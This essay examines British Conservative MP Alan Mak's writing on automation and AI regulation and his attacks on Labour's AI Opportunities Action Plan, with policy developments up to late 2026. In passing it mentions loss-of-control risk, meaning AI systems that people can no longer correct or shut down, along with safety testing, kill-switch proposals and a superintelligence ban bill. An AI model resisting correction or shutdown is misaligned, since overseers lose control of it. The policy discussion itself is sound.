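# Alan Mak on artificial intelligence, the Fourth Industrial Revolution and Conservative technology policy

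## Who is Alan Mak, and what did he argue about automation before 2024?

Alan Mak is a British Conservative politician who has represented Havant, on the south coast of England, in the House of Commons since May 2015. He has written about artificial intelligence (AI) and automation since 2016, usually under the heading of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", and was his party's chief spokesman on science and technology from November 2024 to July 2025. He grew up in York, read law at Peterhouse, Cambridge, and began his career at Clifford Chance, a large law firm in the City of London. Before entering Parliament he also ran a small business and invested in several technology start-ups, according to the biography in his *Getting to the Future First* (2017).

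Mak's government posts were junior. He became a whip, one of the ministers who keep the party's MPs voting together, in April 2021. He spent two months as Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury in the summer of 2022, and was minister for industry and economic security from March to July 2024. The Conservatives lost office that July, and Mak held Havant by 92 votes, down from a majority of 21,792 in 2019. After a few months shadowing a junior Treasury minister, he became Shadow Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology on 5 November 2024. A shadow secretary of state questions the matching cabinet minister and puts the opposition's case on that minister's bills, but has no department, budget or power to make decisions. Mak left the front bench on 22 July 2025 to concentrate on his constituency, and Julia Lopez replaced him.

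Most of his writing on automation comes from his years as a backbencher, before 2021.

### The Fourth Industrial Revolution in Parliament

Mak took the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" (4IR) from Klaus Schwab, then executive chairman of the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting. In Schwab's scheme, steam and water power mechanised production in the late 1700s, electricity brought mass production in the late 1800s, and electronics and computing followed from the 1970s. The fourth stage is the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies since about 2000. It includes AI, drones, 3D printers, gene editing and refrigerators that order milk. The dates are imprecise. Mak's 2016 and 2017 timelines start the fourth stage in the "2000s". In *Adapting our Party for the Fourth Industrial Revolution is our greatest challenge* (2019), he moved the start to the late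 2000s and added that it was "not in dispute".

Mak brought the subject to the Commons on 8 September 2016, in time he had secured from the Backbench Business Committee, which schedules debates on topics chosen by backbench MPs. Opening the debate, Mak (2016), in *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, said he believed it was the first on the subject in the chamber. By November he was calling it the "first ever" without that qualification. He suggested that ministers create regional investment funds, adopt a policy of buying British technology, and spend more on broadband and 5G. The motion, which asked the government to keep the UK "at the forefront" of the revolution, passed without a vote and did not commit anyone to specific action. Jesse Norman, the business minister, replied warmly, and in The Huffington Post (2016) Mak called the reply a "bold commitment".

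Peter Kyle, the Labour MP for Hove, seconded the motion. He later became Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Mak shadowed him. In 2016 they disagreed about little. In his speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th September 2016* (2016), Kyle said he expected the change to spread through the economy in years, much faster than earlier revolutions, and that training after the age of 16 came too late for technology firms. Kinnock, another Labour speaker, began his argument in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution will be a defining period for our economy* with rising inequality and weaker job security, which Mak had treated as side effects for the government to reduce.

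In October 2016 Mak founded an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on the subject. An APPG is an informal club of MPs and peers who share an interest, and it has no official status within Parliament, as Parallel Parliament's *Industrial Strategy APPG* notes. It can hold meetings, invite ministers and publish reports, but it cannot compel witnesses, amend a bill or oblige the government to answer. Some groups still do substantial research. King's College London's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, a guide for academics, describes two reports that the group on creative diversity produced with university researchers in 2021.

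Mak chaired the new group and Kyle was vice-chairman. Alan Mak's *Fourth Industrial Revolution All-Party Parliamentary Group* lists the other officers as the Conservatives Nigel Huddleston, Kevin Hollinrake and Lord Willetts (Mak's predecessor in Havant) and Labour's Stephen Kinnock. Philip Hammond, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, formally launched the group on 20 March 2017 before an audience of more than 250. Mak's press release on the launch named eight corporate supporters, including Microsoft, the bank HSBC, the manufacturer GE, the consultancies Deloitte and Boston Consulting Group, and the gambling company Sky Betting & Gaming.

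The group mainly held events, and companies with an interest in the subject paid for some of them. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, sponsored a panel on manufacturing in November 2016, and EEF, the manufacturers' organisation, arranged it. Two staff of GAMBICA, a trade body for automation and instrument makers, attended. GAMBICA's *Parliamentary Panel Event on the Fourth Industrial Revolution and UK Manufacturing* recorded "a plug for Oracle" from the sponsor's speaker and a forecast from Kyle that the revolution would take at least 30 years to come to fruition, much longer than he had told the Commons eleven weeks earlier. It also commented, "It was not clear from this session what the brief was." When GAMBICA looked for the group's policies, it ended up reprinting the 20 recommendations from Mak's own pamphlet.

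Microsoft sponsored a later panel on digital skills, where the number of British adults without basic digital skills was put at about 12.6 million, according to Microsoft's *'Bad for them and bad for the UK'*. In October 2017 Schwab came to the group's autumn reception, where the digital minister, Hancock, used his speech *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* to open a £25 million competition for 5G trials. So the group could attract senior ministers and give them a platform, which is a fair part of what APPGs are for. Mak, its founder, gave up the chair when he became a minister in 2021, and the group "no longer operates", according to Alan Mak's *Technology and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*.

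### The economic argument

Mak made most of his case in two pamphlets. The Free Enterprise Group published *Masters of the Revolution* on 14 November 2016. The group brought together free-market Conservative MPs and received administrative help from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a think tank. Mak (2016) reports on his website that Greg Clark, the business secretary, spoke at the launch and said the recommendations "could not be better phrased". *Getting to the Future First*, published a year later, collects five essays from ConservativeHome, a website for party members.

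Mak's argument starts with rivalry between countries. In *Masters of the Revolution*, he describes "a global race for economic success" in which Britain should build an early lead, because others will if it does not. The 2017 pamphlet cites as a warning the Qianlong Emperor, who told George III in 1793 that China had no use for British manufactures. Mak says China suffered for that attitude for two centuries.

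The race is the weakest part of Mak's argument. Most of the benefits he listed (cheaper goods, better-run factories, fewer chores) come from using technology, and a country can gain a great deal from using technology invented elsewhere. Mak himself moved towards this view in One Nation Conservatives' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an essay from the recovery after Covid-19, where he asked for regional funds to help small firms adopt existing technology. He complained that national innovation grants favoured research and that small firms lacked the time to bid for them.

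Mak's next argument concerned productivity, the output a country gets from each hour of work, where Britain had long lagged its competitors. He argued that automation would cut costs, which would lower prices and free up money for research, and that new industries would then hire workers. He quoted a Barclays estimate that an extra £1.24 billion of investment in automation could add £60.5 billion to manufacturing output over a decade. He did not question this estimate, which implies nearly £50 of added output for every extra pound invested.

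Mak's best example is a Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany. Over 25 years Siemens automated almost 75 per cent of production there, and productivity rose by almost 1,000 per cent while the workforce stayed the same size. But a factory can keep the same headcount after such a rise only if it sells vastly more than before. A maker of industrial controls with a world market may manage that, but a supermarket that automates its tills will not see a similar rise in food sales. Shop work was one of the cases that worried Mak most. In 2019 he contrasted Amazon's checkout-free stores with the high-street shop his parents had run, where he had worked, and noted that British supermarkets employed 1.1 million people.

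Mak never denied that automation would eliminate jobs. In the 2016 pamphlet, he predicted that the labour market would split into skilled or creative work at the top and very low-skilled work at the bottom, and that older and poorer people would find it hardest to retrain. He expected owners of capital to gain first, but thought the resulting inequality was "probably limited to the short term" because workers would retrain and schools would adjust. By 2019 he was more confident, writing in *Build an Opportunity Society means nobody is left behind* that technology would likely create "many more" jobs than it destroyed.

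Mak based this optimism on history. He wrote that new forms of work have replaced roughly half of American jobs every 60 to 90 years. The same pamphlets include warnings of automation on a similar scale within about 20 years. If those warnings came true in full, jobs would turn over three to four times as fast as before, and past experience would be a poor guide to how well people cope. His account of the 1980s also makes it hard to call the disruption "short term". In the 2019 articles he conceded that mining and industrial communities felt left behind under Margaret Thatcher, and that parts of the North still felt the decline of heavy industry more than thirty years later.

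His remedies were mostly about skills. In 2016 he called for more adult education, tax relief for firms that train their staff, and a benefits system that concentrated on retraining people whose whole industry had shrunk. In 2017 he proposed a National Skills Review at the start of each Parliament, modelled on the regular defence review, to identify which skills machines were making redundant. He also wanted the government to spend the savings from automating public-sector administration on doctors, nurses, police officers and teachers, but only after it had eliminated the deficit.

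Mak rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen whether or not they work. He called it "defeatist", cited an International Labour Office estimate that it would cost 20 to 30 per cent of GDP in most countries, and said that every country to try it, "from Kenya to Finland", had found it expensive and ineffective. The last claim was overstated, because Finland had tested payments on 2,000 unemployed people, and a charity was running the Kenyan trial, which still had years left. Cost is a better objection, but Mak didn't specify how large the payment would be or which benefits it would replace, and the cost depends on both.

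### What he wanted the state to spend

In an interview for IBTimes UK's *Can robots and politics mix?*, Mak described government's role as "limited". He saw it as an enabler, a funder of first steps and a champion abroad, and he disliked "picking winners". But his recommendations, few of which are costed, call for a good deal of public spending on chosen technologies, including new research centres for AI and robotics.

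| Proposal | Figure he gave | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Regional 4IR investment funds (2016) | None | Central government and Local Enterprise Partnerships (local bodies of councils and businesses), as loans or equity |
| A national centre for vaccines and bio-security (2016) | None | The existing overseas aid budget |
| Government purchasing of British-made technology (2016) | None; each department would report yearly | Existing procurement budgets |
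| Emerging Technologies Investment Fund (2017) | No total; a London fund had used £14 million to attract £64 million of private money | Two national funds that already existed |
| Research and development (2017) | 3% of GDP by 2030, with the state's part at 0.7% by 2027 | Mostly business |

The research target of 3 per cent of GDP is the only large figure in Mak's proposal. He reported that the UK spent £31.6 billion on research and development in 2015, or 1.68 per cent of GDP, of which public sources supplied 0.5 points. Reaching 3 per cent would have taken about £25 billion more a year in an economy of that size. With the state at 0.7 per cent, spending from all other sources would have had to nearly double, from roughly 1.2 to 2.3 per cent of GDP. Mak acknowledged that most of the gap lay in the private sector, but he left the hardest part of the proposal, how to close that gap, to a "RoadMap"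 that ministers and business would draw up together.

### The quarrel with Corbyn

Mak admitted in the pamphlet that Labour had promised the same 3 per cent by the same year in its June 2017 manifesto. He still accused the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and the shadow chancellor, John McDonnell, of a "Luddite, trade union-focused agenda" of taxing robots, regulating heavily and frightening voters with "a dystopia they have created themselves". He called the loss of Uber's London licence "just a foretaste" of a Labour government.

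A robot tax was a real point of difference, and Mak reasonably objected that investors would take their money elsewhere. The Uber example is weaker, because Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, refused the licence in September 2017 on public safety grounds, and Uber kept operating while it appealed. The charge of scaremongering is weaker still. Tom Watson, Labour's deputy leader, had warned that automation could eliminate up to 11 million British jobs, according to IBTimes UK, while Mak put the number at risk at 15 million in his own pamphlet.

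Mak's tone also varied with his readership. In *Time to lead a new industrial revolution*, published in The Times in October 2017, Mak and Schwab wrote that policymakers should take up the subject "in a way that transcends party politics". They described the new technologies as the setting for "the next great debate about the value of free markets". The same sentence reappears in the ConservativeHome pamphlet with "battle" in place of "debate" and a "resurgent Left" as the enemy.

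By June 2019, when the Conservatives were choosing a new leader, Mak had made automation a question of party survival. In three ConservativeHome articles under the title "Conservatism 4.0", he argued that technology, not Brexit, was the party's biggest challenge in the years ahead. The party needed industrial towns to win a majority, he wrote, so every job lost to robots without a replacement would make winning harder. He proposed skills training and more power and tax revenue for the regions. In the last article, *Four Freedoms should define the Conservatives in the digital age*, he called for lower corporation tax and lighter regulation, but he also listed the dominance of a few technology firms among the problems Conservatives had to solve, a concern absent from the 2016 pamphlet's main argument.

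### The forecasts, ten years on

The pamphlets drew their urgency from three estimates of the jobs at risk from automation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at "high risk", over a period Mak gave as the next twenty years. The accountancy firm PwC thought that up to 30 per cent of British jobs could be at risk by about 2035. The Bank of England's figure was 15 million British jobs, for which Mak gave no date.

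The forecasts do not fit together well. Britain had about 32 million people in work in 2017, so PwC's share comes to fewer than 10 million jobs, while the Bank's 15 million is nearly half of all employment. The press release for the APPG's launch wrongly called 15 million "up to a third" of UK jobs. More important, a job at risk is one that machines might become able to do, and the title of Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper asks only how "susceptible" jobs are. Mak did not describe this risk consistently. His pamphlet said the Bank's 15 million jobs were at risk of "being lost", while his article with Schwab said the Bank warned that automation would "transform" millions of jobs. The two forecasts with deadlines cannot yet be fully checked, because both deadlines fall in the 2030s.

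Mak wrote in his 2016 pamphlet that "proponents of the 4IR" expected AI to expose mid-skill, mid-wage white-collar jobs to automation within five to ten years, which means between November 2021 and November 2026. He was reporting other people's view, and did so conditionally, but he based his warning about a divided labour market on it. The predicted timing was good, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six years after the pamphlet. AI systems now write software, draft documents and answer customers' questions, which covers much of the administrative and service work he had named.

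He was less accurate about the order in which work would be automated. He expected creative work to resist automation longest and urged schools to protect it for that reason, yet writing and illustration were among the first things the new systems could do passably. He also expected driving to be automated early. The 2017 pamphlet highlighted an Uber lorry that had driven itself 120 miles across Colorado with 50,000 cans of beer, and noted that Britain had 250,000 lorry drivers. Uber closed its self-driving lorry business the next year, and in 2021 Britain had a shortage of lorry drivers.

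Exposure to automation does not necessarily lead to unemployment, and the pamphlet's claims about unemployment are still hard to test. It does not estimate how many people would be out of work or define how long the "short term" lasts. A drop in hiring for junior office jobs would fit Mak's account, but a weak economy or higher payroll taxes could also cause one. His central claim was that displaced workers would find new and better jobs. Testing that would require following the same workers for years after they lost their old jobs, because the national employment rate does not track individuals.

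## How does he think AI should be regulated, and what does he say about its risks?

Mak proposed training as the remedy for lost jobs and did not want the government to slow the technology down. He has argued since 2016, first as an argument about Brexit, that regulators should let new products reach the market unless there is good evidence that they are dangerous.

### The case against precaution

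Under the precautionary principle, a government may restrict a possibly harmful technology before anyone has proved the harm. The EU treaties apply the principle to environmental policy, and EU regulators also use it for food, chemicals and health. In his 2016 pamphlet, Mak described a stricter rule, under which inventors must prove a product harmless wherever some risk exists, even without a scientific consensus that it is dangerous. He summed it up as "if in doubt, don't innovate" and wanted Britain to drop the principle when it left the EU. Under the European Commission's guidance from 2000, which is milder than his account, officials should keep restrictions proportionate, examine the costs and benefits of acting or not acting, and revise their decisions as evidence comes in.

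His best example is genetically modified (GM) crops. He wrote that EU hostility drove the German chemical company BASF and the American seed company Monsanto to give up crop research in Europe. The EU's food safety agency had found several GM crops as safe as ordinary ones, but national governments still kept farmers from growing them. That supports Mak's complaint, although the obstacle was politics more than a lack of proof that the crops were safe.

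Mak also blamed the EU's Clinical Trials Directive for making Britain less attractive for testing new medicines. The EU adopted it in 2001, and member states had to apply it from 2004. This example fits his argument less well, because researchers complained mainly about paperwork and about countries applying the same rules differently. The EU had also agreed a replacement in 2014, two years before the pamphlet.

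Later safety assessments have weakened the pamphlet's third example. Mak quoted David Willetts, a former science minister, who had criticised the EU for banning bisphenol A, a chemical used to harden plastic, from babies' bottles. Willetts thought the exposure was too low to matter. In 2023 the EU's food safety agency cut its safe daily limit for the chemical by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute thought this much too strict, but its own new limit was 20 times lower than the EU's previous one.

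In 2017 Mak softened his position and proposed a "British Innovation Principle", a legal duty on every public body to assess both the risks of a technology and how a policy or regulation would affect innovation. Mak wrote that the duty would sit "alongside – rather than replacing" the precautionary principle, to show that Britain was not abandoning health and safety standards.

Mak's proposal is modest, because a regulator could record the harm to innovation and still ban the product. Since March 2017, many British regulators had also had a similar duty to consider economic growth. The Conservatives governed for more than six years after the pamphlet came out but did not pass Mak's version.

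### Harms that nobody can undo

The strongest objection to Mak's approach is that some harm is irreversible. A regulator can wait for proof that a face cream causes rashes, then withdraw it, and the rashes will heal. But if an engineered organism spreads through the wild, the damage will already be happening by the time the regulator has proof. Governments addressed such cases in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Mak's account of the precautionary principle doesn't mention irreversibility.

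He has not answered this objection directly. He came closest in 2017, when he decided to keep the precautionary principle, which would let a regulator act early against a permanent danger. But he did not explain which principle should take priority when the two conflict, which is when a regulator most needs guidance.

His clinical trials example suggests a better reply, which he did not make. Delay can also do permanent harm, because patients may die waiting for a medicine. That is a good reason to consider the harm from delay, especially where doctors can stop a trial that goes wrong. It is a weaker reason to rush a product that nobody can recall, such as an AI model released online for anyone to copy.

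Mak also argued that if Britain holds back from exploiting AI, other countries "will not hesitate" to do so, by which he meant that Britain would lose business. The same point weakens the case for Britain taking precautions alone, since a ban in one country would not stop a danger that crosses borders. It also strengthens the case for an international agreement.

### The institutions he wanted

Mak favoured light regulation and new advisory bodies. In 2016 he backed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. The Commons Science and Technology Committee had proposed the commission to examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI. Mak agreed that it should start developing principles and consider how AI might later be regulated. In the same recommendation he told the government to resist "aggressive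 limits on innovation", citing techUK, the technology industry's trade association, which had warned about over-regulation.

In 2017 he also proposed a National Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which would bring companies and universities together on one site to turn late-stage research into products. A National Advisory Council on AI and Robotics, based at the institute, would coordinate discussion of policy and regulation among businesses, charities, pressure groups and voters. Mak didn't say who would appoint the council or whether ministers would have to respond to its advice. Basing it at an institute meant to attract investment would also have made its independence harder to protect.

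In the November 2017 Budget, the government announced something similar, a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised ministers and had no power to regulate companies.

In *The case for embracing technological advances must be made now*, first published in October 2017, Mak argued that Britain had given the world Greenwich Mean Time and, with the right leadership, could also set the "social and ethical boundaries" of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. But when governments chose the Greenwich meridian in 1884, most of the world's shipping already used charts based on it. Britain has no such position in AI, and the EU has a better claim to one because companies that want to sell to its consumers have to follow its rules.

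### The risks he names

Besides lost jobs and inequality, Mak's two pamphlets raise three main risks from the new technologies.

| Risk | Mak's example | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A billboard at Piccadilly Circus with hidden cameras tracking cars and pedestrians | Rules on how companies collect and use data, with no detail |
| Driverless cars | A car that must either hit a child or swerve and injure its passengers | "Regulatory frameworks" for such decisions |
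| Cybersecurity | Attackers who used internet-connected devices to take down sites including Twitter and Spotify | Cooperation between government, industry and universities |

Mak worried partly about how these risks would affect public opinion. In 2016 he wrote that ministers should address concerns about privacy and safety "so that they do not dominate the debate" and hold back useful products. This is a sensible political point, but it treats a risk as important when voters notice it, so a danger that few people understand would get little attention.

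The Conservatives later went further on driverless cars than Mak had asked. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024 while he was a minister, a self-driving car needs official authorisation before it can use the roads without a driver in charge. It must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The manufacturer therefore bears the burden of proof before any accident, much as it would under the precautionary principle as Mak describes it.

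On cybersecurity, he saw that a country relying on AI and connected devices would be easier to attack. He did not discuss attackers using AI, which had become a pressing concern by November 2026. Andy Burnham, who had by then replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister, told a committee of MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

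Neither pamphlet discusses loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down, or catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon. The 2017 pamphlet comes close to the first subject twice. Mak wrote that AI would be too complex to govern with Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics", the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people, but he then turned to data and privacy. He also quoted Elon Musk on robots taking jobs, but did not mention that Musk had told American state governors in July 2017 that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation".

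Mak's omission of these dangers is easy to excuse in 2017, when few British politicians were discussing them, but harder to excuse in 2025, when he was his party's technology spokesman and regularly praised the last government's work on AI safety. His Commons contributions from November 2024 to June 2025, collected in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), include questions about children's safety online but nothing about loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

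### His defence of the Sunak government

Mak defends three decisions on AI by the government of Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024: staying outside the EU's AI Act, holding the first international summit on AI safety, and founding the AI Safety Institute.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Sunak's government instead published principles and asked existing regulators to apply them, without a new law. In a January 2025 article, *Labour is squandering Britain's lead on the AI revolution*, Mak called the Act "prescriptive" and "anti-innovation" and described staying out of it as "a Brexit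 benefit".

Brexit did give Britain that choice, because a member state would have been bound by the Act. The benefit is smaller for British companies that sell AI systems in the EU, since they must comply anyway. Mak's criticism of the Act gained some support in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. He was less careful in citing Emmanuel Macron, the French president. In the article he wrote that Macron had admitted the EU's approach made it uncompetitive, but in the Commons he claimed that Macron had "rejected" that approach. Macron had criticised the Act in December 2023, but France joined the other member states in approving it two months later.

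Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They took on no binding duties, but the summit came closer to Mak's Greenwich ambition than anything else Britain has done on AI. Mak has praised the summit several times without discussing the dangers described in the declaration.

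The AI Safety Institute, founded the same month, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It depends on developers' cooperation, because no law requires them to hand over their models. Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Burnham gave Mak's side some support in November 2026, when he told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for establishing the institute, which he called "a global asset", according to Byrne's transcript.

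Mak also credited the Conservatives with the world's third-largest AI market, or "ecosystem" in other speeches. The claim is defensible, and the Labour government's own AI plan repeated it. Stanford University's AI Index ranked Britain third for private investment in AI in 2024, but its $4.5 billion was well below China's $9.3 billion and America's $109.1 billion. Tortoise Media, which ranks countries on a wider set of measures, put Britain fourth that year, behind Singapore.

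It is harder to judge how much of this the Conservatives "delivered", as Mak put it. In 2016 he cited four AI companies, DeepMind, VocalIQ, SwiftKey and Magic Pony, as evidence of British strength, but American technology companies had already bought all four.

In a February 2025 speech, Mak accused Starmer of skipping "the international AI summit of world leaders", which the Conservatives had started. Starmer had indeed missed the Paris summit earlier that week and sent Kyle in his place. Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, partly because ministers thought it did not sufficiently address national security. Mak did not say in the speech whether he would have signed it, although that decision mattered more for policy than Starmer's absence.

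### "Last resort" and "crucial"

Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Kyle said a frontier AI bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers. Labour then repeatedly delayed publishing the bill.

In his January 2025 article, Mak urged Starmer to keep regulation "a last resort rather than a first" and accused Labour of holding back the AI industry with "red tape and suspicion". Six months later, on ConservativeHome, he listed the delayed AI bill among Labour's failures and called it "crucial for setting standards in this rapidly evolving field".

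The two statements can be reconciled, because a government can leave most AI to existing regulators and still legislate for a handful of developers whose mistakes could do great harm. Sunak's ministers held roughly this view. In February 2024 they wrote that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once governments understood the risks better. A Conservative could therefore have argued in July 2025 that voluntary testing was no longer enough and that legislation, the last resort, was now needed. Mak could also have argued that companies invest more readily when they know the rules, or that Britain needed its own law before it could influence other countries' laws.

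He made none of these arguments. The ConservativeHome article does not explain what the standards should cover, which companies they should bind or who should enforce them. His Commons contributions in Parallel Parliament's collection mention neither the bill nor the institute's new name. On this evidence, his complaint in July was mainly that Labour was slow. That is not enough to show that Mak wanted the bill Labour had promised, or that he had changed his mind since January.

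### The frontier AI bill in late 2026

By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced the bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Better infrastructure would remove the other barrier, the lack of energy and data centres.

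Narayan (2026) sounded readier to act in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but announced no frontier bill in that passage. He compared the AI Security Institute's work to that of the first factory inspectors, whom Parliament created in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison supports legislation as well as inspection, since factory inspectors had statutory powers and the institute relies on companies' consent.

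Meanwhile, in October, the government sought some powers by adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from attack. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If it became law, the clause could do part of the frontier bill's job without the full debate that a separate bill would bring.

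Some parliamentarians wanted much more. In September peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, including an "AI kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The next day the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including Conservatives, asked Burnham to support it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbench bills rarely become law without the government's help.

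The Conservative leadership stayed close to Mak's position of January 2025. Kemi Badenoch, the party leader, warned in July 2026 that AI firms "won't come here" if Britain overregulates, and she also blamed energy costs and weak capital markets (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). Her argument is about investment and leaves open whether the party would support binding duties for the few frontier AI companies, the question Mak had left unanswered a year earlier.

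On 30 November Burnham gave his clearest statement on the subject. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute stressed its uncertainty. He called for an international agreement on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and out of the hands of bad actors. Britain would pursue the agreement as a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also lists a new cabinet committee on AI and another £500 million for testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences, but not a frontier AI bill. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent but did not announce a legal duty.

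## Do his criticisms of Labour's AI plan, supercomputer decision and energy policy hold up?

Mak made his fullest attack on Labour's AI policy on 13 January 2025, ten weeks after becoming shadow technology secretary. That day the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations for using AI to raise economic growth. Kyle had commissioned it in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had also advised Sunak's government.

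### What Clifford proposed

Clifford's report for the UK government, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), has three parts. The first covers AI developers' need for computing power, data, skilled people and workable regulation. Clifford wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded pool of computing power for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. He also proposed "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity sooner.

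The second part advises public services to try out AI products on a small scale and spread the ones that work. The third part calls for a new government unit to back British companies at the frontier of AI. Clifford compared this approach to that of Japan's trade ministry in the 1960s and contrasted it with the "invisible hand" of the market.

Kyle told the Commons that the government was accepting all 50 recommendations. But in the written response, published the same day as part of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers agreed to 47 and partly agreed to two, on a British media dataset and on visas for foreign AI graduates. On the remaining one, copyright reform, they reported only that they had launched a consultation.

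Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) records that Mak thanked Clifford, whom he had known for many years, but called the plan late, unfunded, vague and full of jargon. He also objected to two new "quangos".

### Timing, money and delivery

According to Mak, the plan was ready in September 2024 and due in November, and Kyle did not dispute those dates in his reply. Mak called the plan three months late, though by his own account it was two, and a delay of that length matters little when the main targets are for 2030. The later delay to the compute strategy, which was meant to explain how ministers would reach the twentyfold target, mattered more. Ministers had promised it by spring 2025 but had not published it when Mak reviewed Labour's first year for ConservativeHome in July. It came out later that month.

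Mak was right about the money at the time. The response attached no new public spending to the recommendations and left funding to the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The £25 billion it mentioned was private investment in data centres. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) also expected much of the detail to follow during the year, but not before spring.

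In July 2025, Mak still described the plan as "lacking both funding and a clear delivery strategy", although the government had allocated money for it at the Spending Review in June. The government gave the AI Security Institute £240 million and the National Data Library, which will open public datasets to researchers, more than £100 million. It also set aside up to £500 million for the new unit backing British AI companies.

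His complaint about delivery was partly fair. Ministers gave a timeline for every recommendation, but for 20 of the 50 they promised only an update or further details by the date shown. When Clifford advised the government to "procure smartly from the AI ecosystem", its full response was that DSIT, Kyle's department, "will procure smartly from the AI ecosystem". Other commitments were specific, such as a first growth zone at Culham in Oxfordshire with a data centre starting at 100 megawatts.

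A year later, ministers reported that they had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update lists five growth zones and AI assistance with a third of NHS chest X-rays. The government was assessing its own progress, and some commitments required little more than publishing guidance. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, graded the result "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) questioned whether infrastructure was keeping up with private investment. These criticisms are reasonable because the plan is behind in places, but Mak was wrong to claim in July 2025 that it "never got going".

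The figures for computing power are less impressive than they look. According to the infographic issued with the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update, public AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops in a year, which is 5 per cent of the 420 targeted for 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, measured here at the low precision that AI can tolerate. Nearly all the increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that Sunak's government announced in 2023 with £225 million of funding. Mak could have claimed much of the credit for his own party, but his July review does not mention the machine.

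### Quangos, clusters and jargon

A quango is a public body that works at arm's length from ministers. Mak feared that two quangos would tie companies up in "red tape". He named one, the AI Energy Council, and the other was probably the unit for backing British companies, later called the Sovereign AI Unit. Neither fits the definition well, because two cabinet ministers chair the council and the unit started inside DSIT. The council brings together energy and technology companies to give advice. Neither body regulates anyone, so it is hard to see how they would create red tape.

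Mak had also proposed many new bodies himself. His 2016 pamphlet called for a vaccines centre, a robotics council, an AI commission and a series of national research institutes, for which he named five fields. That makes at least eight bodies if each field had its own institute. Some closely resembled what he attacked in 2025.

| What he attacked in January 2025 | What he had proposed |
|---|---|
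| A council of ministers and companies to advise on energy for AI | A Leadership Council where government, universities and industry would work on a robotics strategy (2016) |
| A unit to support British AI companies | Regional investment funds and a national Catalyst Fund for inventors combining several technologies (2016) |
| "Clusters" | New start-up clusters and science parks (2016); "more regional R&D clusters" (November 2024) |

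The robotics council conflicts with his later position, but the research institutes do not, because a laboratory produces something that an advisory committee cannot. Mak could reply that he objected to the total number of quangos, since he also accused Starmer of announcing one almost every week, but that isn't a reason to oppose a council on energy in particular. Mak also mocked the word "clusters" less than two months after listing clusters among his own objectives on ConservativeHome. He meant regional centres of research, while Clifford used the word for groupings of computers, data and researchers.

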